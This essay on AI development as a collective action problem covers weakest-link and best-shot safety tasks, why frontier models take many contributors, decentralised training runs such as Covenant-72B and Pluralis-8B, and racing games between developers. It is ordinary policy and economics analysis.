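Suppose five AI developers each have some chance of getting through a period without causing a severe accident, and that these chances are independent. In this invented example, the chance is 0.99 for each of four careful developers and 0.80 for a careless one. The chance that nobody causes a severe accident is then 0.99⁴ × 0.80, or about 0.77. Making the four careful developers perfect would raise it only to 0.80, while improving the careless one to 0.90 would raise it to about 0.86.

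The same improvement raises the overall chance only slightly more when the careless developer makes it. Raising one careful developer from 0.99 to 1.00 adds about 0.8 percentage points, and raising the careless one from 0.80 to 0.81 adds about 1.0. The main difference is that the careless developer has twenty points left to gain, while each careful developer has only one. Each point may also take the careless developer less effort, since it presumably hasn't yet taken the easy precautions.

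Whether the developers' accidents are independent makes little difference here. Developers could share a flaw, such as the same faulty safety test, and then have accidents in the same circumstances. If the careful developers had accidents only when the careless one did, the overall chance of avoiding an accident would be 0.80, the same as the weakest link's. If no two developers ever had accidents in the same period, it would be 0.76. Throughout that range, the careless developer accounts for most of the risk. Whether accidents coincide would matter much more with many developers of similar quality.

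### Which rule fits which task in AI

Research on computer security has already sorted tasks this way. *Decentralisation Conscious Players And System Reliability* (2022) gives three examples from a software project. A program's correctness can depend on the weakest link, the programmer who introduces bugs. Finding its vulnerabilities depends on the total effort of all the testers. The system architect's contribution follows the best-shot rule. One software project can therefore involve all three rules, and AI development involves at least five.

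Discovering a safety technique is a best-shot problem, meaning that the most successful effort determines the result. For example, once one team has found a reliable way to detect deception in a model, a second team that finds the same method adds little beyond confirmation. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) suggest that formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) and methods for making models more robust could work this way. They argue for concentrating resources on such problems.

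Only one team needs to succeed, but nobody knows beforehand which one will, so it helps to have several trying, particularly if they take different approaches. If five teams each have an independent 10% chance of finding a safety technique, the chance that at least one finds it is about 41%. The teams can get this benefit without coordinating, but unless they publish, the discovery will protect only the users of one company's models.

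Getting every developer to adopt the technique is a weakest-link task when the aim is to prevent a harm that any one of them could cause. If four developers install a safeguard against helping with biological weapons and the fifth does not, a determined user will go to the fifth. Other safeguards help even if only some developers adopt them. A method that stops chatbots from giving dangerous medical advice protects the users of each chatbot that has it, so the benefits add up, and the developer with the most users contributes the most.

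Universal adoption does not always require an agreement. Blomquist and colleagues list reliability improvements that also make systems perform better, which developers have a commercial reason to adopt anyway. Universal adoption is much harder if the technique is costly. Developers may then leave a country that enforces it for places with lighter rules, known as "regulatory flight", which makes the weakest link a jurisdiction instead of a company.

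Testing is closest to a sum. Twenty people who search a model for flaws will usually find more than ten will, and it doesn't much matter who employs them. But some of their findings will overlap. If each tester independently finds half of the flaws, two testers find 75% and three find about 88%. Varian's model allows for this, because the chance of success can rise with total effort at a diminishing rate. Contributions also add up only among testers with similar skills, since no number of people who are good at tricking chatbots can replace one virologist. Testers can add to the total without a common plan, but sharing their findings would help them avoid duplicating work.

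Blomquist and colleagues also put the joint development of standards for assessing safety in this category. That seems right for writing the standards, which requires many people's knowledge. But whether the standards do any good depends on who uses them, which for the most dangerous models is again a weakest-link problem.

An industry-wide pause in training more powerful models has a threshold, because the frontier can keep advancing until every developer able to advance it has stopped. If one of three leading developers stops, the other two can continue. Dozens of smaller companies that can't advance the frontier could carry on training without changing the result. Barrett's book has a separate chapter on mutual restraint, meaning agreements about what states ought not to do, and a pause is the same kind of restraint among companies.

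That makes a total halt a weakest-link task among the leaders. But a pause can also succeed by slowing progress enough for safety work to catch up, which might not require every leader to join. The number of developers needed also depends on how long the pause lasts. If the nearest follower is nine months behind, the leaders can stop for six months without it, but a two-year pause would have to include it. A 2023 open letter called for a pause of at least six months that included "all key actors", and which developers count as key depends on the length of the pause.

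Of these tasks, a pause is the most likely to need deliberate coordination. Several developers are very unlikely to stop at the same time for unrelated reasons, and each would normally want to know that enough others were stopping before it gave up its position.

A training run fits the product rule when one failed part spoils the whole. If someone has corrupted the training data, or the training code contains a serious error, the model will be bad even if the chips, network design and other parts are good. The parts must also fit each other, so the developer has to coordinate the work through instructions to its employees and contracts with outside firms.

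Actual training runs tolerate more mistakes than the simplest product rule implies. The team behind Olmo 3 lost time to crashes but still finished the model, and it tested data in small experiments before committing to a long run. Kremer describes a variant for work like this, in which people catch mistakes between stages and stop working on a defective item. For example, one of Rembrandt's assistants would prepare the canvas and another would paint most of a figure, and Rembrandt would paint the face and hands only if that work was acceptable. Kremer shows that in this variant the most skilled workers should do the later stages, because a mistake there destroys more valuable work.

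In AI development, the harm from a mistake therefore depends on when someone notices it. A team might lose a few days if bad data turns up in a quick experiment, but would have lost about six weeks if nobody had noticed the same data until the end of Olmo 3's pretraining. The product rule is thus a good description of faults that stay hidden until late, but a poor description of obvious ones, such as a broken chip that an engineer replaces.

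Gans and Goldfarb apply the same rule to automation in *O-Ring Automation*, where the qualities of a worker's tasks multiply together as in Kremer's theory. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the remaining ones and can do them better. Automating one task therefore changes the gain from automating the next, so it is a mistake to judge the tasks one at a time.

### Whether AI safety is a weakest-link good

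People who call AI safety a weakest-link good mean that everyone is only as safe as the least careful developer. The basic reason, according to Blomquist and colleagues, is that unsafe development anywhere could put everyone at risk. They compare it to disease control, which requires surveillance everywhere because an outbreak in one country can cross borders. They rightly do not apply the rule to all of AI safety.

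The comparison holds when a single developer can bring about the harm and nobody else can contain it. Deliberate misuse is the clearest case. Suppose a developer publishes the parameters of a model that can help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Even if competitors' models refuse every such request, a person who wants help needs only one model that complies, and nobody can recall the published one. The product rule suits accidents, because any developer can have one, with a probability that depends on how careful it is. Someone who intends harm will instead seek out the model with the weakest safeguards, so the minimum determines the result.

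Studies of conflict describe the same imbalance. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) models a contest in which the defenders are only as strong as their weakest member and the attackers are as strong as their best. Kovenock and Roberson quote the IRA's statement, "We only have to be lucky once," which it made after failing to kill Margaret Thatcher.

For misuse, the relevant minimum is the lowest level of care among developers whose models are capable enough to do the damage, not among all developers. A hobbyist who trains a tiny model with no safeguards is less careful than any large company, but the model can't do much harm, so the hobbyist matters as little here as Monaco does to climate change.

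The claim fails where other people can make up for a careless developer. For example, the fifth developer might release a model that is very good at finding software flaws and will help anyone break into a computer. If other companies have already used their own models to find and repair the same flaws, attackers gain little from the new one. Varian models a simple version of this contest, in which the chance that a system fails depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If defence is cheap enough relative to what the defender stands to lose, the attacker gives up, and the defender does just enough to deter further attacks. Varian's model is about computer systems in general, and whether AI makes defence cheaper than attack is still an open question.

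Suppose, using the invented figures from earlier, that outside defenders contain three out of four accidents before they become severe, whichever developer causes them. The careless developer's chance of causing a severe accident drops from 20% to 5%, and each careful developer's drops from 1% to 0.25%. The chance of getting through the period without a severe accident rises from 0.77 to about 0.94, even though no developer has become more careful. This gain is bigger than the gain from raising the careless developer's chance of avoiding a severe accident to 0.90.

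But defenders can have weakest links too. A browser maker can protect nearly all its users by writing one repair and sending it out automatically. Hospitals with old equipment may each have to install a repair themselves, and an attacker can pick one that hasn't. The same careless release could therefore be harmless to people's browsers but disastrous for a hospital. Containment also takes time, and defenders could probably do little about an accident that was over before they noticed it.

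The weakest-link claim is strongest for severe harms that spread faster than anyone can respond, and for misuse that needs only one badly guarded model. It will apply to more companies as more become able to build dangerous models. In the original example, with no outside defenders, adding a sixth developer as careless as the fifth would lower the chance of avoiding a severe accident from 0.77 to about 0.61.

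## Why more capable AI takes many people and organisations

The usual argument that nobody can build frontier AI alone has three premises:

1. A frontier model needs advanced chips, electricity, data, software, research and a great deal of money.
2. No single actor can supply all of these.
3. Somebody has to fit them together.

If all three are true, making AI more capable takes collective action. The argument is easy to make about a single person, but whether it also holds for a single company or government depends mostly on chips.

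### Chips, power and money

Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use for training, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, along with Google's TPUs. To print the finest circuits, TSMC uses extreme-ultraviolet machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands sells. ASML gets its mirrors from Zeiss and its lasers from Trumpf, both in Germany. The chips also need fast memory beside the processor, and nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

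Chip makers can buy these machines only from ASML. At the end of 2024, ASML had more than 40,000 employees and TSMC more than 80,000, most of whom have probably never thought about how to train a language model.

Google comes closest to supplying itself, since it designs TPUs and trains Gemini, but it still buys manufacturing and memory from other firms. If a company or state bought the whole supply chain, the second premise would be false for organisations, but the owner would still need people to do the work, such as polishing the mirrors.

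Money is the only input that one person could conceivably provide. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, its largest model of 2024, on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026). At roughly $30,000 each, a typical price at the time, the chips alone would have cost about half a billion dollars, and leading developers now use more of them. A billionaire could pay for that, but other people would still do nearly all the work.

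### The people who work on a model

The contributor lists in developers' technical reports give a rough idea of how many people work directly on a model. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 names more than 3,000 people. *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists about 270 people in research and engineering and 48 in business and compliance at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for its small team.

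Some teams are much smaller. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 43 people for a model from SK Telecom in South Korea. Eighteen worked on the model, 20 on data, two on computing infrastructure and three on business and compliance. Even this team had outside help from the South Korean science ministry, provided through two public agencies.

Developers decide whom to list. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed et al., 2026) includes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in the same alphabetical list as the engineers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour et al., 2026), about a model from the start-up Reflection AI, also lists dozens of people alphabetically. Readers can't tell from such lists how long each person worked on the model.

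The lists also leave out most of the people outside the company. PyTorch, an open-source library that many developers use to train models, has had more than 3,000 contributors. The lists often omit data workers too. For research published in 2022 on teaching GPT-3 to follow instructions, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers.

Synthetic data reduces the need for such labour but also takes work to produce. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports no new algorithms in the post-training of a later DeepSeek model. All the substantive changes were in the data, which came from large automated pipelines that engineers had to build and check.

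### Why research takes teams

Researchers work in teams partly because some projects are too much work for one person, but teams have also grown in fields where projects are small. *The increasing dominance of teams in production of knowledge* (Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi, 2007) examined 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. The average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 over 45 years. Expensive equipment can't fully explain this growth, because mathematicians need hardly any, and the share of mathematics papers with more than one author still rose from 19% to 57%.

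Team papers also attract more citations. In the 1950s, the most-cited science papers were more likely to have a single author. By the end of the period, a team paper in science or engineering was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least 1,000 citations, and leaving out self-citations didn't change the pattern. This doesn't prove that teamwork makes research better, since good researchers may attract more collaborators.

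One of the three, the economist Benjamin Jones, offers an explanation for the growth of teams (Jones 2008, *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*). Nobody is born knowing what earlier researchers discovered, so as a field accumulates knowledge, newcomers have more to learn before they can add anything. They can study for longer, or learn a narrower area and rely on colleagues for the rest.

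Jones's patent data fit this account. The average number of inventors per US patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the century, and it rose in all 36 technological categories. Inventors' average age at first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade, and solo inventors became less likely to switch fields. Teams were larger in fields with deeper knowledge, which Jones measured by tracing each patent's chain of citations back through earlier patents.

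Inventing the microprocessor took people with different skills. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn it into a working chip design. Federico Faggin did, and according to the history that Jones quotes, he may have been the only person in the world who could. The work on DeepSeek's V4 was at least as varied. It included a new attention mechanism, low-level GPU code, storage systems and tests of Chinese business writing, and it would be hard to find one person with expertise in all of these.

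The Effective Altruism Forum post *against the burden of knowledge* disputes that the burden of knowledge explains why progress has become more expensive. It suggests that ideas may face growing obstacles on the way to becoming products, or that scientific institutions may waste the extra money they receive. If they do, some of the growth in team size could also be waste.

The rise in research effort is better established than the reason for it. Chad Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues argue in *Great Ideas Are Getting Harder to Find* (2017) that ideas take more research to find, though they haven't run out. Every frontier model depends on chip research, and in a 2020 paper the same group, which includes Nicholas Bloom, estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

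The burden of knowledge mainly explains why one person isn't enough, since most papers and patents have only a handful of authors. Developers need teams of 300 or even 3,000 because an AI model has many parts and they are in a hurry to build it. A dozen people with every necessary skill could perhaps do the same work over ten years, but their model would no longer be at the frontier when they finished.

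### What fits the work together

Training a large model requires close coordination, starting with the machines. In the standard method, thousands of chips each do part of the work and exchange results before any of them can go on to the next step. One failed chip can therefore stall the whole run. Meta's Llama 3 405B run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Avraham and colleagues explain that engineers cope by saving the model frequently, keeping spare machines ready and using software that detects faults and restarts the run. This is much easier when one organisation controls all the chips.

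The developer also has to fit people's work together. *DeepSeek-V4* describes how DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, then combined them into a single model by distillation. The company could train each specialist independently, but someone had to decide which ones to train and how to combine them.

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase explained why people do this kind of work inside firms. He argued that prices can coordinate production, but using a market has costs, because people have to find out prices, negotiate contracts and predict what they will need. An employee signs one contract and then follows instructions, within limits. A firm tends to grow until organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it from someone else.

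This describes AI developers well. They can buy electricity under a long contract because they know roughly how much they will need, but they can't sensibly write a contract for each experiment, since this week's results determine what they want to try next week. Google's TPUs are a mix of the two, since Google designs the chips itself and TSMC manufactures them.

Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) explains how people can coordinate without a boss. Hayek argued that no central planner could gather all the scattered knowledge an economy depends on. In his example, tin becomes scarce and its price goes up. People who buy tin start to use less, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. In the same way, a phone maker might put less memory in its next phone because AI developers have driven up the price, even if nobody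 at the company follows AI.

Prices coordinate firms less effectively when there is only one supplier. If ASML can't make enough machines, TSMC can't buy them from a competitor, and a new chip factory takes years to build. Firms in the chip industry therefore also coordinate deliberately with their own suppliers and customers, through long contracts, advance payments and discussions of future designs well before production begins.

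Sometimes a developer adapts to the chips it can get. DeepSeek trained V3, an earlier model, on chips that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market under US export rules. The connections between chips in the same server were slower than usual. According to Avraham and colleagues, this led DeepSeek to drop a common method of splitting a model across chips and to limit how many servers each piece of data had to pass through. DeepSeek could make these changes without having to plan the model with Nvidia.

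Open-source projects rely more on shared rules. Anyone can propose a change to PyTorch, and maintainers decide whether to accept it. Many contributors work for companies that use the library, but those companies don't run it as a single firm. Facebook started PyTorch and handed it to a foundation in 2022.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of de Neufville and Baum's paper lists government regulation, private markets and community self-organising as the main ways to solve collective action problems. Firms presumably count as part of private markets. But Coase argued that the inside of a firm works quite differently from a market, and most of the close coordination in AI development happens within firms.

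### Dependence without a common plan

A model can depend on all these people even if no one planned their contributions as a whole. Engineers began working on extreme-ultraviolet machines decades before anyone needed them to make chips for language models, and they had their own reasons, as did the people who wrote the web pages in the training data.

The capability argument therefore supports the conclusion that a frontier model takes many contributors and that its developer must coordinate closely with its staff and main suppliers. It does not show that rival developers have to agree with each other, or that anyone has to oversee the whole chain from mirrors to chatbots.

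It also leaves open whether the closest coordination must happen inside a firm. Several groups have tried to train a large model without a firm.

### Training a model with strangers

The best-known early attempt was BigScience, a research project that ran from 2021 to 2022. More than 1,000 researchers from over 60 countries took part, and the company Hugging Face coordinated them. They divided into working groups on subjects such as data, model design and evaluation, and agreed on an ethical charter. Their model, BLOOM, had 176 billion parameters and covered 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages.

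The community was spread around the world, but it trained BLOOM on a single public supercomputer, Jean Zay, near Paris. Training took about three and a half months on 384 GPUs, under a grant worth about €3 million. OpenAI's GPT-3 was almost exactly the same size, and the 2020 paper that introduced it had 31 authors, so a model of that size clearly didn't need a thousand people. But BigScience's members also wanted to do the research openly and to include languages that companies had neglected, and a large, varied group helped with that.

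More recent projects have also spread out the computing. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes an earlier run in which volunteers with consumer hardware completed in 22 days work that would have taken a standard eight-GPU machine more than three months. Only approved participants could join.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction in *Covenant-72B*. Participants, or "peers", could join without permission and leave whenever they liked. Together they trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens.

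Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for the constant exchange of results in a data centre, so Covenant's peers communicate rarely. Each peer has a full copy of the model and trains it for 30 steps on its own share of the data. It then compares its copy with the shared version and sends only the biggest differences, in a rough numerical form. This makes the message more than 146 times smaller. The peer keeps a record of what it left out and adds most of it to its next calculation, so that small differences can build up until they are worth sending. Each peer then makes the same update:

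θ′ = θ − α × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_R) / R

Here θ is the old shared model, θ′ is the new one, and R is the number of peers whose work counts in that round. Each Δ is the compressed difference between the old shared model and one peer's newly trained copy. The number α sets the size of the update and was 1 for most of the run. With α at 1 and no compression, the new shared model would be the average of the peers' copies.

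An average of strangers' work is easy to spoil, by accident or on purpose, so a program called a validator scores the contributions. It uses small samples of text to check whether a peer's update improves the model's predictions, and compares the improvement on the data assigned to that peer with that on other data. A peer whose update helps more on the other data gets a negative score, because it may have copied someone else's work. Only the best-scoring updates go into the average. A blockchain called Bittensor supports the system, which rewards peers for useful work.

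The result was good for a model trained this way. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while Meta's LLaMA-2-70B scored 65.6%. Meta's model, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens, did better on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, with 84.3% against 80.6%. But LLaMA-2 came out in July 2023 and was well below the frontier by March 2026, when Lidin and colleagues published their report. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash was trained on 45 trillion tokens, about 40 times as many as Covenant-72B.

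Anyone was allowed to join, but the organisers expected each peer to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. At one point, too few peers took part to keep the training on schedule, and the organisers had to extend it. A firm with its own data centre can have many other problems, but it doesn't rely on outside participants to supply chips.

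Avraham and colleagues let contributors use much cheaper equipment by giving each one only a piece of the model. They divided Pluralis-8B, which has 8.6 billion parameters, into seven stages. Each contributor's machine handled one stage and sent its results over the internet to a machine handling the next. Over 40 days, 330 contributor machines, most with consumer GPUs, trained the model on 500 billion tokens. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, yet the run was 63% as efficient as a comparison run in a data centre.

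The machines in each stage also periodically average part of their work. In experiments with a smaller model, training suffered only when fewer than about 85% of them took part in the averaging, and it recovered once the failing machines were out of the group. This is close to a threshold rule, since contributors could come and go freely as long as enough others were working properly.

Pluralis Research, the company behind the run, designed the protocol and hosted the services that saved copies of the model and monitored progress. A gatekeeper program checked each machine's software, admitted it and assigned it a stage. Pluralis says that no single entity orchestrates the cluster, which is true of the moment-to-moment routing of work but not of these other functions. The contributors were a bit like Salomone-Sehr's self-absorbed dancers, who can perform a piece together just by following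 someone else's steps.

These runs are good evidence that a set of rules can replace a single hardware owner, at least for models of this size. Someone still has to write the rules, and no such run has yet produced a model near the frontier.

### What DeepSeek's small team started with

DeepSeek is a better counterexample, because it has come close to the frontier with far fewer people than Google. *DeepSeek-V4* puts the model about three to six months behind the best in reasoning. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* claims results on par with frontier models on standard tests of computer tasks, but reports a gap on tasks that need expert scientific knowledge or involve images. These are the company's own evaluations. Its claim that V4.1-Flash can complete over 95% of real-world tasks is hard to assess without knowing which tasks it counted.

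A developer doesn't need 3,000 people to get near the frontier. DeepSeek got there with about 318 named contributors to V4, ten of whom had left by the time of the report. It is less clear whether DeepSeek can stay there with so few, because the V4.1-Flash report three months later lists about 591. The categories are loose, since a few people listed under research in the first report are under business in the second, but the total nearly doubled.

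The team also relied on a great deal of other people's work. V4 uses the transformer, which eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced in 2017. Researchers outside DeepSeek developed Muon, the method V4 uses to adjust its parameters during training. The engineers wrote some of their GPU code in TileLang, a specialised programming language. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek adapted an earlier design called YOCO so that the model could read long inputs with fewer computing resources. It also tested the model inside two coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

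DeepSeek's best-known cost figure also covers only the final training run. The company estimated that this run, for V3 in 2024, cost about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. It said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people who repeated the number left this out. Renting GPUs at that price depends on someone having already built a data centre full of them.

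Being slightly behind also helps. A follower can see which products and abilities are possible and avoid some of the leaders' failed experiments. DeepSeek has published many of its own methods, so others can now save time in the same way. Each company needs fewer employees as a result, because it relies more on work done elsewhere.

### What one person can rebuild

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, released nanochat in October 2025. Its roughly 8,000 lines of code take a small chatbot through the main stages of training. For around $100, a user could rent eight H100 chips for four hours and train a model capable of simple conversation. A model trained for about 12 hours scored higher than GPT-2 on a combined measure of several tests.

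GPT-2 was one of the most capable language models in the world when OpenAI announced it in 2019. Six and a half years later, one person with a few hundred dollars could use nanochat to train a comparable model in half a day. Building an AI model of a given ability therefore doesn't always take a large organisation.

But Karpathy's users build on other people's work. Like a student using *OpenLanguageModel*, they depend on PyTorch and on chips. Their main training text is FineWeb-Edu, which Hugging Face filtered from a public archive of web pages and Pluralis-8B also used. Most importantly, they already know what works, whereas in 2019 it was not obvious that making this kind of model bigger would be worth the money.

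The number of people it takes to build a model with nanochat therefore depends on whether one counts past work. Only one person has to do anything new, but that person relies on work that thousands of others did earlier. Most of them have finished, and nobody needs to ask for their help again. Their past work doesn't give them any say in what happens next or require them to coordinate with anyone today.

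The claim that advanced AI needs many people is much better supported for today's frontier than as a general rule. Frontier developers now need scarce chips, huge sums of money and hundreds of skilled people who can work quickly on unsolved problems. The evidence doesn't show that a particular level of ability will always need so many people. As methods and tools improve, one person may eventually be able to train a model as capable as today's best, although the frontier will probably have moved on by then. AI systems that do research could also let developers work with fewer people.

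Without other people's continuing help, hardware will be harder to get than code, data or published methods. Those can be copied at almost no cost, even decades after their creators have lost interest. A GPU can serve only a limited number of users at once, needs electricity whenever it is running, and eventually wears out. One person training a model alone would still depend on people working that day in power stations and data centres, and before long on people making new chips.

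## When developers' interests agree and when they conflict

Chip makers and AI developers both gain when they trade, so they need little persuading to cooperate. Cooperation is harder for rival developers because each wants to be ahead. But they share an interest in preventing accidents. All of them would suffer if an accident turned customers or governments against AI, and none would survive the worst accidents people worry about. Whether they can protect that shared interest depends on how much each could gain by neglecting it.

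### Collective action problems, public goods and free riding

In a collective action problem, the parties each follow their own interests and together produce an outcome that is worse for all of them than one they could have reached by cooperating. Much collective action doesn't involve this problem.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, also make beliefs part of their definition of a collective action problem. All the parties would be better off if they all cooperated, but each *believes* that it is in its interest not to. An older and stricter definition, from the philosopher Jon Elster, required that not cooperating benefit each party whatever the others did. Askell and colleagues require only that it benefit each party given what that party expects the others to do, so distrust can be enough to create the problem.

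The phrase "worse for all" refers only to the parties themselves. A price war is a collective action problem for the companies in it, but their customers benefit from the low prices, and antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from solving the problem by fixing prices. If every AI company profited from hurrying and only outsiders were harmed, the companies would have no collective action problem among themselves and so no reason to want a pact, though the outsiders might want a law.

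Public goods, such as clean air, often lead to collective action problems. A GPU is not a public good, because its owner can keep others from using it and one user's work leaves less computing time for others. A secret safety technique is partly like a public good, because any number of developers could use it at once, but its inventor can keep them from learning it. Publishing the technique makes it a public good.

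Suppose five developers can each spend $1 million on safety research and publish the results, and each $1 million spent saves each developer $400,000 by preventing accidents. A developer that pays gets back only $400,000 from its own spending, so paying costs it $600,000 whatever the others do. If all five pay, each saves $2 million for its $1 million. If only four pay, the fifth saves $1.6 million for nothing, but if all five try to free-ride like this, nobody does the research.

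A public good can still be produced despite free riding. If one of the five were so large that spending $1 million of its own saved it $1.2 million, it would fund the research on its own, and the others would benefit without paying.

Free riding can also make companies too slow. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model firms deciding when to release an AI system that may be unsafe. A firm may release too early to get the advantage of being first, and this is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. But a firm may also wait too long in order to learn from a rival's release. Which happens depends on whether firms gain more from being first or from watching a rival.

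### Agreeing on a standard

Developers' interests mostly agree when they need a common technical standard. Suppose two developers are choosing a format for connecting their models to other companies' software. Formats A and B work equally well, but customers will pay only if both developers pick the same one. Each developer gets 3 if the formats match and 0 if they don't. Neither gains by switching away from a match, so each only needs to know which format the other is choosing.

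Usually one developer has already built a format of its own. If the first developer designed format A, both using A might be worth 3 to it and 2 to the other, and both using B the reverse. They may argue about which format to use, but each would still rather share the other's format than use different ones. Once they have settled on one, nobody has to enforce the choice.

When their interests agree, developers may not even need to negotiate. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools and data, in November 2024. By the following April, OpenAI and Google had both announced they would support it. The firms coordinated through a shared rule that one of them proposed and its competitors found useful.

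A standard for safety testing is harder to agree on than one for connectors. Thorough tests may cost one company more than another, and a company can claim to follow the standard while testing less than it requires. Skipped tests may go unnoticed for years, unlike a mismatched connector, which fails immediately.

### One game between two developers

Now suppose two developers each choose between being careful, which means testing thoroughly before each release, and being hasty. The first number in each cell is the first developer's payoff, and the second is its rival's.

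| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **First developer is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First developer is hasty** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Haste gives the first developer 4 points instead of 3 if the rival is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival is hasty. Haste is better either way, and the rival faces the same choice, so both are hasty and get 1 point each when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help, because a developer that believes its rival's promise still does better by being hasty.

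Suppose instead that a developer that is hasty while its rival is careful gets 2 rather than 4, perhaps because customers avoid a company known for skipping tests. Each developer now does best by being careful if its rival is careful, since 3 is more than 2, but still does best by being hasty if its rival is hasty. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag if they work together but only a hare if they hunt alone.

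In a stag hunt, each developer's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If the rival is careful with probability p, care is worth 3p on average and haste is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, so care is better when p is above one half. Two developers who would both rather be careful can still end up hasty because neither is confident enough in the other. The stag hunt is therefore a collective action problem under Askell and colleagues' definition but not under Elster's.

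Good evidence that the other side will be careful is enough to solve the stag hunt, but to solve the prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs, for example with a fine or an enforceable contract. Askell and colleagues point out that anything that solves the prisoner's dilemma will also solve the stag hunt, but not the other way round.

Dealing with the same rival repeatedly can change the payoffs without any outside help. Suppose that after each round of the original dilemma there is a 50% chance of another. One strategy is to start careful and switch to haste for good if the rival is ever hasty. Two developers who follow this strategy each expect 6 points in total. An always-hasty developer facing this strategy expects 5, because it gets 4 in the first round and only 1 in each later round, while its rival expects 1. Two always-hasty developers expect 2 each. These payoffs make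 the game a stag hunt, and the careful strategy is again the better choice if the probability that the rival is following it is above one half. But this works only if each developer can see what the other did.

If mutual haste in the original table were worth −1 instead of 1, the developers would be in a third kind of game, known as chicken. A developer facing a hasty rival would do better to be careful and get 0, but each would prefer to be hasty while the other is careful. Trusting a rival to be careful would therefore give a developer more reason to hurry, instead of less.

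People disagree about which game describes AI development. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that a prisoner's dilemma describes the situation of rivals building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people). It argues that the benefits of winning may be overestimated, that racing has serious risks for the racer, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. The last argument is about the rules of the game as well as the payoffs, because neither side can influence the other if both choose only once and at the same time.

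### Five factors that favour care

Askell and colleagues set out the general version of this calculation. Let a be the payoff when both are careful, b when only you are careful, c when only you are hasty, and d when both are hasty. Care is the better choice if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Changing any quantity in the formula can make care more attractive. The table applies their five factors to the stag hunt above, changing one payoff at a time for both developers.

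| Factor | Change | Care pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises, payoffs stay the same | 1/2 |
| Shared upside | Both careful: 3 becomes 4 | 1/3 |
| Low exposure | Careful alone: 0 becomes 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Low advantage | Hasty alone: 2 becomes 1 | 1/3 |
| Shared downside | Both hasty: 1 becomes 1/2 | 1/3 |

Raising the payoff to a careful developer with a hasty rival by half a point therefore helps as much here as raising the payoff to mutual care by a whole point. In the original prisoner's dilemma, the same four changes would not make care the best reply to a careful rival. For that, being the only hasty developer would have to be worth less than mutual care. Even then, a developer would do better by being careful only if it was confident enough that its rival would be careful too.

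The factors also affect each other. If one company shows that it trusts another, the other has more reason to trust it, and distrust can spread the same way. Askell and colleagues therefore think a little forgiveness is useful, since it keeps one misunderstanding from permanently ending cooperation.

Laws and markets can change several payoffs at once. Liability for harm, for example, reduces what a company can gain by cutting corners alone and makes the outcome worse for companies if they all do it. Drug companies also want to reach the market first, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues explain that regulation, liability and customers make them bear more of the cost of their failures. AI companies bear less of that cost, partly because customers can't easily judge how safe a complicated model is and partly because much of the harm may fall on people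 who never bought the product.

Companies can also set up schemes to regulate themselves. The US nuclear industry has an organisation that inspects power plants and shares good practice, and the chemical industry has a programme called Responsible Care. The nuclear scheme has the better reputation, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose penalties. In the game, a scheme without penalties can increase trust, but it does not change the temptation to be the only hasty company.

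Askell and colleagues assumed that being first is at least moderately valuable, but acknowledged that it may not be, since latecomers often do better in other markets. All three worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, so they knew the industry well but also had a stake in how people saw it.

### An early model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report that became a journal article in 2016, models any number of teams racing to build the first very powerful AI and shows how the danger changes with the number of teams. A model with only two developers and two choices can show how a race goes wrong, but not how the number of competitors affects the danger.

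Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever safety levels the losers chose.

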